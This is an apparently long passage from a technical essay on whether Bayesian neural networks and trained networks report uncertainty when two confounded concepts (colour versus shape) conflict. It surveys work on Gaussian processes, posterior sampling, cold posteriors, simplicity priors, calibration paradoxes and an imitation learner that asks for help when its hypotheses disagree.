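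### Exact inference in very wide networks

For networks whose layers are infinitely wide, researchers can calculate the posterior without sampling. Under suitable priors, such a network with random weights becomes a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel k(x, x′) specifies how strongly the values at two inputs vary together, and the network's architecture and weight prior determine the kernel. If the function values f at the training inputs are known exactly, the value at a new input x* has

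mean = k*ᵀ K⁻¹ f

variance = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ K⁻¹ k*

Here K holds the kernel's values for pairs of training inputs, and k* holds its values for x* paired with each training input. The two-feature model is a small case with the kernel x · x′. Its second training input mirrors the first, so we need only the first. That input is (1, 3), with a function value of 5, so K is 10 and k* is 1 − 9 = −8. The mean is −8/10 × 5 = −4 and the variance is 10 − 64/10 = 3.6, as before.

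In a Gaussian process, the training labels affect the mean but not the variance. Replacing the labels with random ones and keeping the same kernel wouldn't change the variance at the red square. The variance therefore measures how far the training inputs determine the function at a new input, given the kernel, not whether two concepts that fit the labels disagree there. A flag has to use the mean as well, since a variance of 3.6 produces far more doubt around a mean of 0 than around a mean of −8.

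D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, compared kernels on simple two-dimensional data. With the RBF, a common kernel that depends only on the distance between inputs, uncertainty was low near the training data and high elsewhere. With the kernel of a wide ReLU network, uncertainty didn't follow the data in this way. HMC on networks of moderate width produced patterns similar to the exact calculations, so the difference came from the priors rather than poor approximation. In an experiment with handwritten digits, an ordinary test digit could have much higher uncertainty than a picture of clothing.

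They also describe a learner with only two hypotheses, g and h, which differ at every input. Once the data have ruled out h, the learner is certain about every input, even those unlike anything it has seen. If the two hypotheses were the colour and shape functions, the data would never rule out either one. The learner would keep its prior odds at the red square, as in the earlier odds table, but would be certain about any red circle, even one unlike those it has seen.

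Good prior knowledge may make the problem worse. D'Angelo and Henning fitted data from a repeating pattern with the RBF kernel and with a kernel that builds in repetition. The second had about half the test error (0.014 against 0.029) and stayed confident far outside the range of the training data, which was appropriate if the pattern continued there. A preference for simple functions similarly improves predictions by ruling out most of the alternatives that would have created doubt.

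*Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports a more positive result for wide networks. The exact Gaussian process posterior for classification gave well-calibrated probabilities when the test data differed from the training data. Calibration means that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The result is useful when the shift doesn't change what the labels mean, but calibration on red squares is undefined until someone decides how to label them. Confident colour answers are well calibrated if people want colour but badly calibrated if they want shape.

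### What newer samplers change

Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that once training has found a good starting point for each chain, sampling takes roughly as long as that training did, whereas older methods took 10 or 100 times longer. They collect results for a residual network with 11.2 million parameters, a vision transformer with 22 million, a convolutional network with 73 million and a subset of 218 million parameters in the language model Llama 3. Sampling gave better log-likelihoods than ensembles for the residual network (−0.26 against −0.30) and the vision transformer (−0.77 against −0.99).

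A posterior-sampling version of the colour and shape experiment is therefore feasible on networks of practical size. But the efficient methods start their chains from trained networks, and Sommer and Rügamer note that in high dimensions each chain stays in a local region. If 19 of 20 trained networks sort by colour and one sorts by shape, and no chain moves from one concept to the other, a simple average over the chains gives shape about 5%. The average would be the same whether the exact posterior probability of shape was 40% or one in a million. It reflects how often gradient descent found each concept, and sampling was supposed to remove that dependence.

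The starting points may also include no shape network. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that independently trained networks for graph data had different weights but computed nearly the same function. Chains started from such networks would begin with almost no disagreement.

Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues extended the result about unconstrained weights, drawing up to 10 million samples from the posteriors of small networks (*On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, 2026). Using a local approximation, they showed that the posterior has the same spread as the prior in every direction in weight space that leaves the network's outputs on the training data unchanged. Larger networks have more of these directions. The weights were still strongly correlated with one another, so the data had affected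 the posterior.

Having many unconstrained directions in weight space doesn't guarantee uncertainty at a conflict input. Some directions don't change the network's function at all. In a ReLU network, for example, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the output the same for every image. Other directions preserve the training outputs but change the answer at the red square, as z does in the two-feature model. Only these can produce a flag, and the spread of the weights doesn't distinguish them from the first kind.

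Kobialka and colleagues also found that predictive scores stopped improving after about 10 to 20 chains, which they take as a sign that an approximate posterior is achievable. That seems reasonable for average performance on familiar data, but not for finding a rare concept. Two confounded concepts make the same predictions on ordinary test images, so finding the second one would not raise the score. Like repeated training runs, 20 chains could easily miss it. Sommer and Rügamer concede that, with a realistic amount of computation, nobody can guarantee that sampling has converged for a large network.

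## Separating approximation error from the prior's own verdict

A trained network's confidence at the red square can come from keeping only one solution or from the prior. Comparing three probabilities for the colour answer shows how much each contributes: the trained network's, the model average under the same prior, and the 50% that a learner with no preference between the concepts would give. The difference between the network's probability and the model average is approximation error. The difference between the model average and 50% comes from the prior, since the training data favor neither concept.

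In the two-feature example, with one feature three times as large as the other, the three probabilities were 98%, 94% and 50%. Approximation accounts for 4 percentage points and the prior for 44. Differences near 100% look small in percentage points, so it helps to convert the odds to bits as well. The MAP solution favors the larger feature by 5.8 bits and the average by 3.9, so approximation adds 1.9 bits. By this measure, the prior accounts for about two thirds of the confidence, and the proportion hardly changes if the second feature is twice or ten times as large as the first.

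Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, describe why people normally approximate the exact average by using the best setting alone. The approximation assumes that most of the average's value comes from settings near the best one, and that predictions vary smoothly there. At a conflict input, however, predictions can vary widely among settings that fit the training data about equally well, as they did in the two-feature example.

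The comparison only works if the network and the average share a prior. Weight decay with coefficient λ corresponds to a Gaussian prior with variance 1/λ, so in their work on corrupted images, Izmailov and colleagues trained the MAP solution with a weight decay of 100 and gave HMC a Gaussian prior with variance 1/100. If the priors differed, part of the apparent approximation error would come from the change of prior.

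### One draw and an average

Suppose colour has 70% of the posterior and shape has 30%, and that training is a perfect sampler, so each run returns one function with exactly its posterior probability. On average, seven runs in ten produce a network that assigns nearly all its probability to colour, and the other three produce one that assigns nearly all of it to shape. The 70/30 split appears only in how often each answer comes up over many runs, so a single network's 99.9% confidence doesn't show that the prior has settled the question.

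This makes it useful to add a fourth number, the average over many independently trained networks:

| Hypothetical case | One network's confidence in colour | Average over many runs | Exact model average | Source of the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training samples a divided posterior faithfully | 99.9% | 70% | 70% | Keeping only one network |
| Training favors colour more than the posterior does | 99.9% | 99.9% | 70% | Gradient descent |
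| The posterior itself is one-sided | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | The prior |

When networks trained from different seeds rely on the same cue, as they did with colour in the experiment with drawn shapes, retraining can't show whether gradient descent or the prior is responsible. Ten unanimous runs also don't rule out that training occasionally produces a network that relies on shape. Showing at 95% confidence that this happens in less than 5% of runs takes 59 unanimous runs, and showing that it happens in less than 1% takes 299.

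When cue choices vary across seeds, as they did for the maze agents, one agent's confidence is very weak evidence about whether the concept is ambiguous. Averaging the agents' predictions would reveal the ambiguity even if each agent were certain. But the share of agents that pursue a goal isn't that goal's posterior probability unless training samples faithfully from the posterior. If 30% of agents pursue the less common goal, its posterior probability could be well above or below 30%.

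The model average also hides whether individual functions disagree. An average of 70% could come from functions that make confident but conflicting predictions, or from functions that all give probabilities near 70%. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (Fisher and Marzouk, 2025) studies networks whose inner-layer weights come from a discrete set, which allows the distribution of predictions to be calculated exactly. This distribution is a mixture of bell curves, and in some settings, solutions with low training error form separate peaks. An approximation with a single peak would miss that structure, so it's worth recording each sample's answer at the red square as well as the mean.

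### How closely training follows the posterior

If training sampled the posterior, the frequencies across seeds would be enough and HMC would be unnecessary. The best evidence that it does comes from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, which compared how often training and the posterior produce each function. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, updates the parameters using a small batch of examples at a time.) In the main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to separate even from odd handwritten digits. They trained it on 10,000 images until it made no errors, then recorded its labels for 100 test images. They did this a million times. They also drew a million samples from an approximate posterior, using the Gaussian process that describes an infinitely wide version of the network.

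There are 2^100 ways to label 100 images, or about 10^30, and the network could in principle express any of them while fitting the training set. Yet the same few tens of these functions held 90% of the probability in both distributions. The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70% of the probability under training and 99.96% under the posterior. Average test error was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the posterior samples.

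The agreement is striking, but it was measured on ordinary test images. Two networks that agree on all 100 test digits count as the same function, even if they disagree on other inputs. If the test set held only red circles and blue squares, "red things are 1" and "circles are 1" would count as one function, and the experiment could not show which a network had learned. Testing on red squares and blue circles instead would distinguish the two, and a million runs would be far more than enough to detect a concept learned in 1% of them.

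The match is also too loose to show that both methods would flag the same inputs. The two probabilities for a function typically agreed to within a factor of ten, which is impressive when the average function has a probability of 10^−30. But if the posterior gave shape a probability of 10% and training found it only 1% of the time, the exact learner would flag the red square at a 5% threshold and the average over training runs would not.

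Mingard and colleagues found that one version of gradient descent is narrower than the posterior. This version, the neural tangent kernel, describes training in the limit of infinite width and infinitely small steps. The functions that appeared in ten million samples from it made up only 77.5% of the posterior's probability and 65.8% of the probability under ordinary training. The researchers were not sure why, but suggested that the tiny learning rate might be the cause.

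Learning rate and batch size offer a practical check, since neither appears in the posterior. Smith and Le argue that the noise from small batches drives training away from sharply curved solutions and toward broad ones, which have more posterior weight. In their approximation, a solution that is four times as sharply curved in one direction has half the weight, so twenty such directions cost 20 bits. The strength of the noise is roughly

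g ≈ εN/B

where ε is the learning rate, N the number of training examples and B the batch size. If changing g changes how often networks sort by shape, with the prior held fixed, at least some of the preference for colour comes from the way the network trains. Mingard and colleagues did find that batch size affected the function probabilities, and that adjusting the learning rate could compensate.

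### Guessing weights until they fit

The Gaussian process in that comparison approximates a real network's posterior. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the approximation requires infinite width and therefore doesn't apply to practical networks. Drawing random weights and keeping those that fit the training data avoids this approximation. This method tests the volume hypothesis, which holds that among weight settings with no training error, those that generalize well take up much more of weight space than those that don't. If so, gradient descent doesn't need a bias toward them to find them.

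*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues) reported that such guessed networks were about as accurate on test images as networks trained by SGD, at least with very few training examples. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison and traced the similarity to the initial weights, which Chiang and colleagues had drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights that large give large outputs, so the loss is already tiny once a network classifies the training images correctly. The gradients then nearly vanish, and training stalls with some images still close to the decision boundary.

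Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 small convolutional networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With Chiang and colleagues' initial weights, SGD averaged 83.6% on test images and guessing averaged 82.8%. With standard initial weights, SGD rose to 96.3%, while guessing stayed about the same. The scale of the weights makes no difference to a guessed network, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive constant doesn't change any label in a ReLU network without bias terms. When they started SGD from guessed networks that already fit the training data perfectly, test accuracy improved in almost every case. So functions that generalize this well must be a small share of those that fit.

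Their experiments with network size help show where the preference comes from. With SGD, wider networks did better and had a larger margin between the images and the decision boundary, but width hardly helped guessed networks. Extra depth hurt guessed networks and either hurt SGD or made little difference. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the effect of width to SGD and the effect of depth to the architecture. The pattern doesn't hold in matrix factorization, a simpler problem often used in theory, where *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that guessing gets worse with width and better with depth.

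A preference for large margins could matter a lot for the red square. If colour changes the pixel values more than shape does, gradient descent may favour colour more strongly than the prior does. Ordinary training would then fall in the second row of the table above, where every seed sorts by colour although the posterior is divided. This is a guess, because none of these experiments used confounded cues.

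*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Peleg and Hein. It uses methods from molecular simulation to estimate how much of the parameter space has each combination of training loss and test performance. On several tasks, the typical network with low training loss performed at least as well on test data as one trained by SGD. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one example it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

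Pakman and colleagues think the disagreement comes from the amount of data. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training images, Yang and colleagues used far more, and Pakman and colleagues tested networks with binary weights over some of the range in between. The table gives gradient descent's lead in test accuracy over the typical network that fits the data, in percentage points.

| Network and images | 30 training images | 300 | 600 |
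|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, digits | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| Deeper, digits | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| Wider, digits | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Basic, clothing | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Deeper, clothing | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Wider, clothing | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

Every lead was smaller at 600 images than at 30, although the deeper network's lead on digits grew between 300 and 600. The typical networks that fit the training data also became more alike in test accuracy as the training set grew. This is a plausible reconciliation, but 600 images is still a small training set and the networks were unusual.

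The trend may not extend to conflict inputs. The gap between training and guessing shrinks because additional images rule out functions that do badly on ordinary test images, leaving fewer ways for the two methods to differ. If gradient descent finds the colour rule more often than its posterior probability warrants, more confounded data will not necessarily correct the bias.

Networks with equal test accuracy can also differ in other ways. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks sampled by volume with networks trained by the optimizer AdamW on modular arithmetic. Both generalized perfectly, but after memorizing some new noisy examples, the sampled networks kept about 95% test accuracy on the original task, while the trained ones dropped to about 75%. This experiment tested robustness, not cue choice, but it shows that a trained network can match sampled ones perfectly on test inputs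 and still not be typical of the posterior.

### The case for averaging over many solutions

Wilson and Izmailov treat ordinary training as a very crude approximation to the posterior that puts all its weight on a single parameter setting. They argue that almost any other approximation should improve on it, and that the size of the improvement depends on the variety of functions the approximation includes.

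Many approximate Bayesian methods explore only the area near one trained solution, so they collect near-duplicates. A deep ensemble, which averages networks trained from different starting points, can reach several distinct solutions. Wilson and Izmailov therefore count it as a form of Bayesian averaging rather than an alternative to it.

One test of this used a small regression problem, where combining 200 HMC chains gave a nearly exact answer. An ensemble of 50 networks came close to that answer, including in the gaps between clusters of data, where uncertainty should be high. A standard method that approximates the posterior around one solution was far too confident in the gaps, and drawing more samples from it didn't help.

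The argument is sound for inputs where the retained solutions differ, but a red square may not be such an input. In a gap between data clusters, the prior allows many different curves and none dominates. At the red square, the colour rule may dominate. If it does, 50 networks that all sort by colour will classify the square in nearly the same way, however different their weights.

Wilson and Izmailov add that Bayesian averaging assumes one hypothesis is correct and is used only because we don't know which one. As data accumulate, the posterior should collapse onto that hypothesis. When concepts are confounded, the data don't identify the correct one, so any collapse onto colour reflects the prior and how the network represents the two concepts.

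### Cold posteriors

Some results that researchers describe as Bayesian come from a modified posterior. A tempered posterior raises the usual product of likelihood and prior to a power:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

At a temperature T of 1, this is the exact posterior. Below 1 it is a cold posterior, which concentrates around the settings with the highest density, and as T approaches 0 only the MAP solution remains. Cooling therefore brings back the approximation error that averaging was supposed to remove. In the two-feature example, it leaves the MAP solution where it was and multiplies the variance at the conflict input by T:

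| Temperature | Variance at the conflict input | Smaller feature's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact) | 3.6 | 6.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 2.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.036 | 1.8% |
| MAP solution | 0 | 1.8% |

Halving the temperature is enough to remove the flag at a 5% threshold. If two functions give definite labels and have prior weights of 2^Δ to 1, cooling changes the odds to 2^(Δ/T) to 1. A 3-bit gap gives shape a probability of 11%. At a temperature of 0.5, the gap becomes 6 bits and the probability falls to 1.5%.

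Izmailov and colleagues tested a temperature of 0.01 on corrupted images. It improved accuracy on some kinds of noise, reduced it on others, and made little difference on average. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, they also used a prior variance of 1/3 in the cold runs and 1/100 in the ordinary ones. That is reasonable for finding each method's best settings, but the comparison at the start of this section needs the same prior in both runs. Otherwise, a difference in results could come from the prior, the temperature, or both.

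Cooling only the likelihood, by contrast, leaves the odds at 2^Δ to 1, because both concepts assign the same probability to every training label and raising those probabilities to any power keeps their ratio at 1. Mingard and colleagues sometimes used a likelihood of this kind in their calculations. It accepts only functions without training errors, and they describe it as a low-temperature version of the usual loss. A result computed this way can still be exact for a learner that assumes the labels are less noisy.

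With smoothly varying outputs, even this milder cooling reduces the doubt. Counting each of the 75 examples in the two-feature model a hundred times raises the combined logit from 5 to about 9 and lowers the probability of the smaller feature's answer from 6.2% to 0.4%, even though none of the examples separates the features.

Another option is to leave the temperature at 1 and put the extra confidence into the prior. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) notes that a prior may depend on the training inputs, but not on their labels. Inference is then exact again, but under a new prior, so the odds between colour and shape have to be measured again. A prior that rewards confident answers on the training images would reward definite versions of both concepts equally, because each labels every red circle and blue square with certainty.

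## Judging whether a confident answer is correct

Suppose comparing a trained network with the exact posterior shows that the prior causes the network's confidence. The gap between colour and shape is 10 bits, so exact inference gives label 1 a probability of 99.9% at the red square. This answer may be correct in one sense and wrong in another.

A confident answer from exact Bayesian inference is coherent, meaning that it follows from the prior and the data by Bayes' rule. A trained network that reports 99.9% when its exact posterior is 70% is not coherent, even if people wanted it to sort by colour. Coherence is a weak standard, though. In a comment on Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Joseph Kadane described someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. These beliefs are coherent, but Kadane expected them to be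 proved wrong within days.

Whether the learner is also calibrated depends on how often each concept is the true one. Suppose someone gives it thousands of tasks, each with its own pair of confounded concepts 10 bits apart, and draws the true concept from the learner's prior each time. The more complex concept is then true in about one task out of 1,025, so the learner is wrong about once in a thousand tasks, which matches its 99.9% confidence. A learner with any other prior would also be calibrated if the true concepts were drawn from that prior.

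But people don't draw the concepts they have in mind from a network's prior. If they mean the more complex concept in half the tasks, the learner is wrong half the time on inputs where the two concepts conflict, even though it is perfectly coherent and 99.9% confident.

The table shows the cost of this mismatch in log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability the learner gave to the right answer.

| How often people mean the complex concept | Learner's error rate | Learner's average log loss (bits) | Average log loss if it knew the frequency (bits) |
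|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 50% | 5.00 | 1.00 |

A learner that answered 50% at every conflict input would lose 1 bit each time, so the confident learner does better as long as people mean the complex concept in fewer than about a tenth of the tasks. The confident learner can do better even with a very inaccurate prior, since at a tenth the prior overstates the odds of the simple concept more than a hundredfold. But some pairs of concepts probably fall outside that range. For example, if the people who label photographs usually mean shape, as human responses to conflict images suggest, a network that strongly prefers texture will often be wrong.

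### The cost of learning the answer

Bayesians have a defense that doesn't require people to draw concepts from the prior. It limits the learner's total loss whichever concept is true, and *Solomonoff induction* gives the short proof. Let w be the prior weight of the true concept, and μ(x) the probability that this concept assigns to the observed sequence x. The learner's own probability for x, written ξ(x), is a weighted sum over all its hypotheses. One term of that sum is wμ(x), so ξ(x) ≥ wμ(x). Taking logarithms gives

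learner's total log loss − true concept's total log loss ≤ log₂(1/w)

The bound holds for every sequence, not just on average. If colour and shape are the only two concepts and shape's weight is 10 bits below colour's, w is 1/1,025 and the excess loss is at most 10 bits. With noise-free labels, the learner incurs all of it at the first red square labelled 0. If 2% of labels are wrong, the excess loss is spread out, with about 5.5, 3.9, 0.5 and 0.01 bits on the first four red squares, all labelled 0.

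Prior probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so a learner that gives some functions more probability has to give others less. A prior that treated all the functions of the seven-input network equally would give each one a probability of 2^-128, while the network's actual prior gave the most common function more than 2^-7. The concepts people care about are probably much simpler than a random list of 128 bits. Even a concept with a prior probability of 2^-30 is far more probable than it would be under the flat prior.

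However, log loss measures prediction error, not harm. A confident mistake adds 10 bits of loss whether it misfiles a photograph or causes something irreversible. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a small ambiguity in people's instructions could have much larger effects when a capable AI bases its plans on those instructions, and that extremely severe harms of unknown likelihood call for precaution. A single action by such an AI could matter more than all its later predictions.

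Letting the severity of a harm affect the decision, rather than the probability, can lead a system to ask a person first, but only if the intended concept is probable enough. At 10 bits, its probability is about 0.1%, and a 0.1% chance of disaster is enough to justify asking. At 40 bits, the probability is about one in a trillion, which few decision rules would act on, even though 40 bits is still a modest total for prediction error. A prior can therefore have a good loss bound and still make the intended concept too improbable to influence what the system does.

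The bound also helps only after someone supplies the correct labels. Suppose the learner has to sort a thousand red squares before anyone checks its work. If people meant shape, it gets all thousand wrong. Its total log loss is still only 10 bits, because it gave the whole set of correct labels a probability of 1/1,025.

### Certainty about one's own calibration

A learner could presumably lose confidence after a long run of mistakes, but a theorem by the statistician Philip Dawid limits how far a coherent forecaster can do so. His forecaster gives a probability of rain for the next day, sees what happens, and makes the next forecast. Someone then picks out days by any rule that doesn't use a day's own weather to decide whether to include it. If the rule picks infinitely many days, the forecaster must be certain that the share of rainy days among them will approach the average forecast for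 those days.

Dawid considered it a paradox that coherence requires forecasters to give probability zero to being badly calibrated, even though they know that real forecasters often are.

Confounded concepts can produce the same situation. Suppose a learner treats its tasks as unrelated, with a 10-bit gap between the simple and complex concepts in each, and someone reveals the intended concept after each task. In the first 20 tasks, people meant the complex concept ten times. The learner's prior gave that result a probability of about 10^−25, but on the next task it must again report 99.9% for the simple concept. Dawid points out that the obvious remedy, recalibrating to something closer to 50%, is incoherent because the learner already knew the track record when it arrived at 99.9%.

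A different prior avoids the problem. Dawid notes that if a model includes the true distribution and the prior covers the whole model, then under mild conditions the forecasts will in fact become well calibrated. In his simplest example, an event has an unknown fixed chance of happening, and every value of that chance is equally likely beforehand. After r occurrences in n trials, the forecast is

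(r + 1)/(n + 2)

This gives 11/22, or 50%, after the 20 tasks when applied to how often people mean the complex concept. If people mean the complex concept in exactly 500 of 1,000 tasks, the learner with the fixed 10-bit gap has a total log loss of about 5,000 bits. The learner using Dawid's formula has a total loss of about 1,005 bits, only 5 more than a learner that assigned the complex concept a 50% probability from the start. So the fault is in a prior that rules out learning what people usually mean, which Bayesian inference itself allows.

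No prior guarantees that a coherent forecaster will be calibrated on every possible sequence, as Dawid suspected and Oakes (1985) proved. In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, the philosopher Gordon Belot describes an adversary that makes any such forecaster miscalibrated by making the day snowy exactly when the forecast probability of snow is below 50%. The equivalent here would be a person who always means whichever concept the learner considers less likely.

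People who label images rarely behave like that, and Belot accepts that his result creates no special problem for a pragmatic statistician. Dawid likewise thought his paradox was harmless for a constructed system, such as a medical diagnosis program, because people use it tentatively and replace it when its predictions fail. Dawid's argument applies to an image classifier only if someone checks its answers on conflict inputs, because its performance on all other inputs will look excellent.

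### Belot's charge of arrogance

In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) argues that this kind of certainty counts against Bayesianism as an account of rationality. In one of his examples, a learner sees an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, one bit at a time, and has to judge whether the whole sequence is periodic. Any finite stretch is compatible with both answers. Suppose the learner is open-minded, meaning that suitable further data could always move its probability for "periodic" to the other side of 50%. An adversary can then show it bits that look periodic until the probability rises above 50%, then bits that don't until it falls below, and so on forever.

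Belot proves that every prior fails on infinitely many sequences. Yet every prior gives the sequences on which it fails a total probability of zero. Belot objects that Bayesianism therefore forbids modesty, even though someone facing such a hard problem might reasonably think they could fail.

Some critics took Belot to be requiring modesty whenever the failures form a topologically large set, a notion of size that doesn't depend on probability. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, agree that such a requirement would be implausible. With a fair coin, for example, the sequences in which the frequency of heads settles at one half have probability one but form a topologically small set. They argue that Belot needs only the weaker claim that modesty should sometimes be permissible. Their own answer develops the philosopher Adam Elga's suggestion to give up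 countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. Without this rule, a Bayesian may give some probability to never finding the truth.

Belot's objection is much weaker for perfectly confounded concepts, because Bayesians admit that they might fail to learn these. In his example, someone hears the results of endless coin tosses and tries to work out the coin's bias and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses reveal only the bias, and a Bayesian doesn't expect to learn the denomination from them. Nielsen and Stewart also note that the convergence theorem doesn't cover hypotheses that observations can't settle. If labelled red squares never arrive, a learner with a 10-bit gap assigns a 0.1% probability to being wrong about them forever. The learner allows for error,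 so the remaining question is whether 0.1% is a reasonable figure.

### Simplicity depends on the language

The 99.9% figure comes from description length, and as the grue example showed, a change of language can reverse a 10-bit gap between two concepts. One answer is to trust only conclusions that hold in every suitable language. *Realism about the external world* (2026) does this by relying on predictions that don't depend on the choice of universal Turing machine. For example, after a long enough run of 1s, Solomonoff's method predicts another 1 on any such machine. This restriction is sensible, but it doesn't support the 99.9% figure. If colour is simpler in one language and shape is simpler in another, the predicted label for the red square won't hold in both.

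Another idea is to average over languages. Suppose one language puts colour 10 bits ahead and another puts shape 10 bits ahead. With equal weight on each, the probability of the shape answer is 50%. With 99% of the weight on the first language, it is about 1.1%, which a 5% threshold would not flag. So someone still has to choose the weights. More generally, Young (2026) proves in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that averaging over all universal machines produces exactly the same class of priors as choosing a single machine. Young also notes that a bad enough choice of machine can make the bound on log loss arbitrarily large.

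*Solomonoff induction* goes further and questions whether calling a prior "simple" adds anything. Every predictor corresponds to some code in which the outcomes it favors have short descriptions. A network that preferred shape would therefore also have a simplicity prior, in a language where shape has a short description. For any computable prediction method, one can construct a universal machine that makes the method count as an approximation to Solomonoff's ideal. Simplicity can therefore justify this network's preference for colour only if there is a separate reason to measure simplicity in the network's language.

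There may well be a reason why a network's measure of simplicity suits its task. Engineers keep the architectures that work, and the architecture largely determines the language in which simplicity is measured. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* cites an argument that standard ReLU networks are nearly optimal for image classification but less suitable for tabular data. If that argument is right, their measure of simplicity suits images because of facts about images, which researchers can investigate.

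### What a good track record supports

The most natural defense of a simplicity prior is that networks with one make good predictions, and a proof from classical learning theory appears to support this. Suppose a learner chooses from 1,000 functions fixed in advance. A function that is wrong on more than 5% of images has less than a 0.95^200 chance, or about 1 in 28,500, of fitting 200 randomly drawn training images. Even if all 1,000 functions were that bad, the chance that any of them fits would be less than about 3.5%. So a function from this set that fits the training images will probably do well on new ones.

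The proof depends on the functions being few, not on their descriptions being short. The online research note *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* illustrates this with a set of programs that have prime serial numbers. Most of them are extremely long, but the guarantee still holds because they are rare. Limiting description length does keep a set small, since there are fewer than 2,048 programs of at most ten bits, but a small set can also consist entirely of long programs.

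The philosopher Daniel Herrmann argued that "anti-Occam" algorithms, which favor the most complex hypotheses, could be as efficient as those that favor simple ones. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that he left out key elements of Occam algorithms that rule out the anti-Occam versions. Even if they are right, the guarantee is limited. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (2024) defends a preference for simpler classes of hypotheses because they have better guarantees, but only relative to the class chosen. If people meant a shape concept and the class contains colour functions but no shape functions, a learner can satisfy the guarantee and still have no way of finding that concept.

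Neural networks don't choose from a small set of functions anyway. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* describes a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels on training images with random ones, and standard networks still fitted the training data almost perfectly. A network that can fit random labels can represent far too many functions for the classical guarantee to explain its success on real labels.

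The paper criticizes newer explanations, including Bayesian ones, for relying on the simplicity of individual functions, which no known theorem connects to good predictions. The name "Occam's razor" makes this substantial assumption look like an established principle. On this view, a simplicity prior describes what successful networks favor but doesn't yet explain why favoring it works.

The paper considers several ways to fill the gap. The world may be simple, people may collect and organize data in ways that leave simple patterns in it, or the assumption may hold only in certain domains, such as photographs, whose statistical structure suits these networks. The proposal about data collection seems plausible for ordinary classification, but the red square is a problem for it. Colour predicts the label so neatly because someone collected only red circles and blue squares. That pattern may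 be an accident of the collection, but a prior that gives more weight to simple patterns will still give more weight to this one.

Even a complete explanation of the networks' success would not settle the choice between colour and shape. The classical theorem and the usual test scores both concern new images from the same source as the training images, and the two concepts label those images identically. The networks' track record is good evidence for preferring either concept to an arbitrary labelling that happens to fit, which is most of what the prior does. But it is no evidence for the prior's remaining 10-bit preference between colour and shape. Evidence for that preference would have to come from earlier tasks in which the favoured concept and its rival gave different labels and people said which one they had meant.

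## Making a Bayesian learner report the ambiguity

With a 10-bit gap between colour and shape, the shape answer is too improbable at the red square to pass even a 1% threshold, but shape is still the second most probable hypothesis in the posterior. Bayes' rule determines the weight of each hypothesis for a given prior, but a warning could still come from having the learner report more than the average or from considering more than one prior.

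### Asking when the leading hypotheses disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes a learner that imitates a person, the demonstrator. At each step, the learner either acts or asks the demonstrator to act. It has a posterior over the rules the demonstrator might be following, which here would include the colour rule and the shape rule.

The learner ranks these hypotheses by posterior weight, with w₁ the largest, and keeps the nth one if

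wₙ ≥ α (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where α is a small number that the designer chooses. For each possible answer, the learner finds the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis assigns to it, and gives that answer with that probability. If the kept hypotheses disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and the learner asks for help with the probability left over.

At a gap of 10 bits, shape has a weight of 1/1,025, or about 0.00098. With α = 0.01, the learner drops shape and labels the red square 1 without asking. With α = 0.0005, it keeps shape. Colour then predicts label 1 and shape predicts label 0, so the lowest probability for each label is zero and the learner always asks. The two hypotheses agree on a new red circle, so the learner labels it without asking.

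Label noise causes less trouble here than it does for a threshold on the average. If 2% of labels are wrong, both hypotheses give a red circle label 1 with 98% probability and label 0 with 2%. The lowest probabilities for the two labels add up to 100%, so the learner doesn't ask. At the red square they add up to only 4%, so it asks 96% of the time. If people mean shape and the demonstrator labels each red square 0, the learner drops colour after four answers and stops asking.

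Cohen and colleagues prove that the true hypothesis stays among the kept ones forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. To limit the chance of losing it to δ, the designer therefore needs

α < δw

If shape is the true concept, α = 0.0005 guarantees only a 49% chance of keeping it. A 95% guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005.

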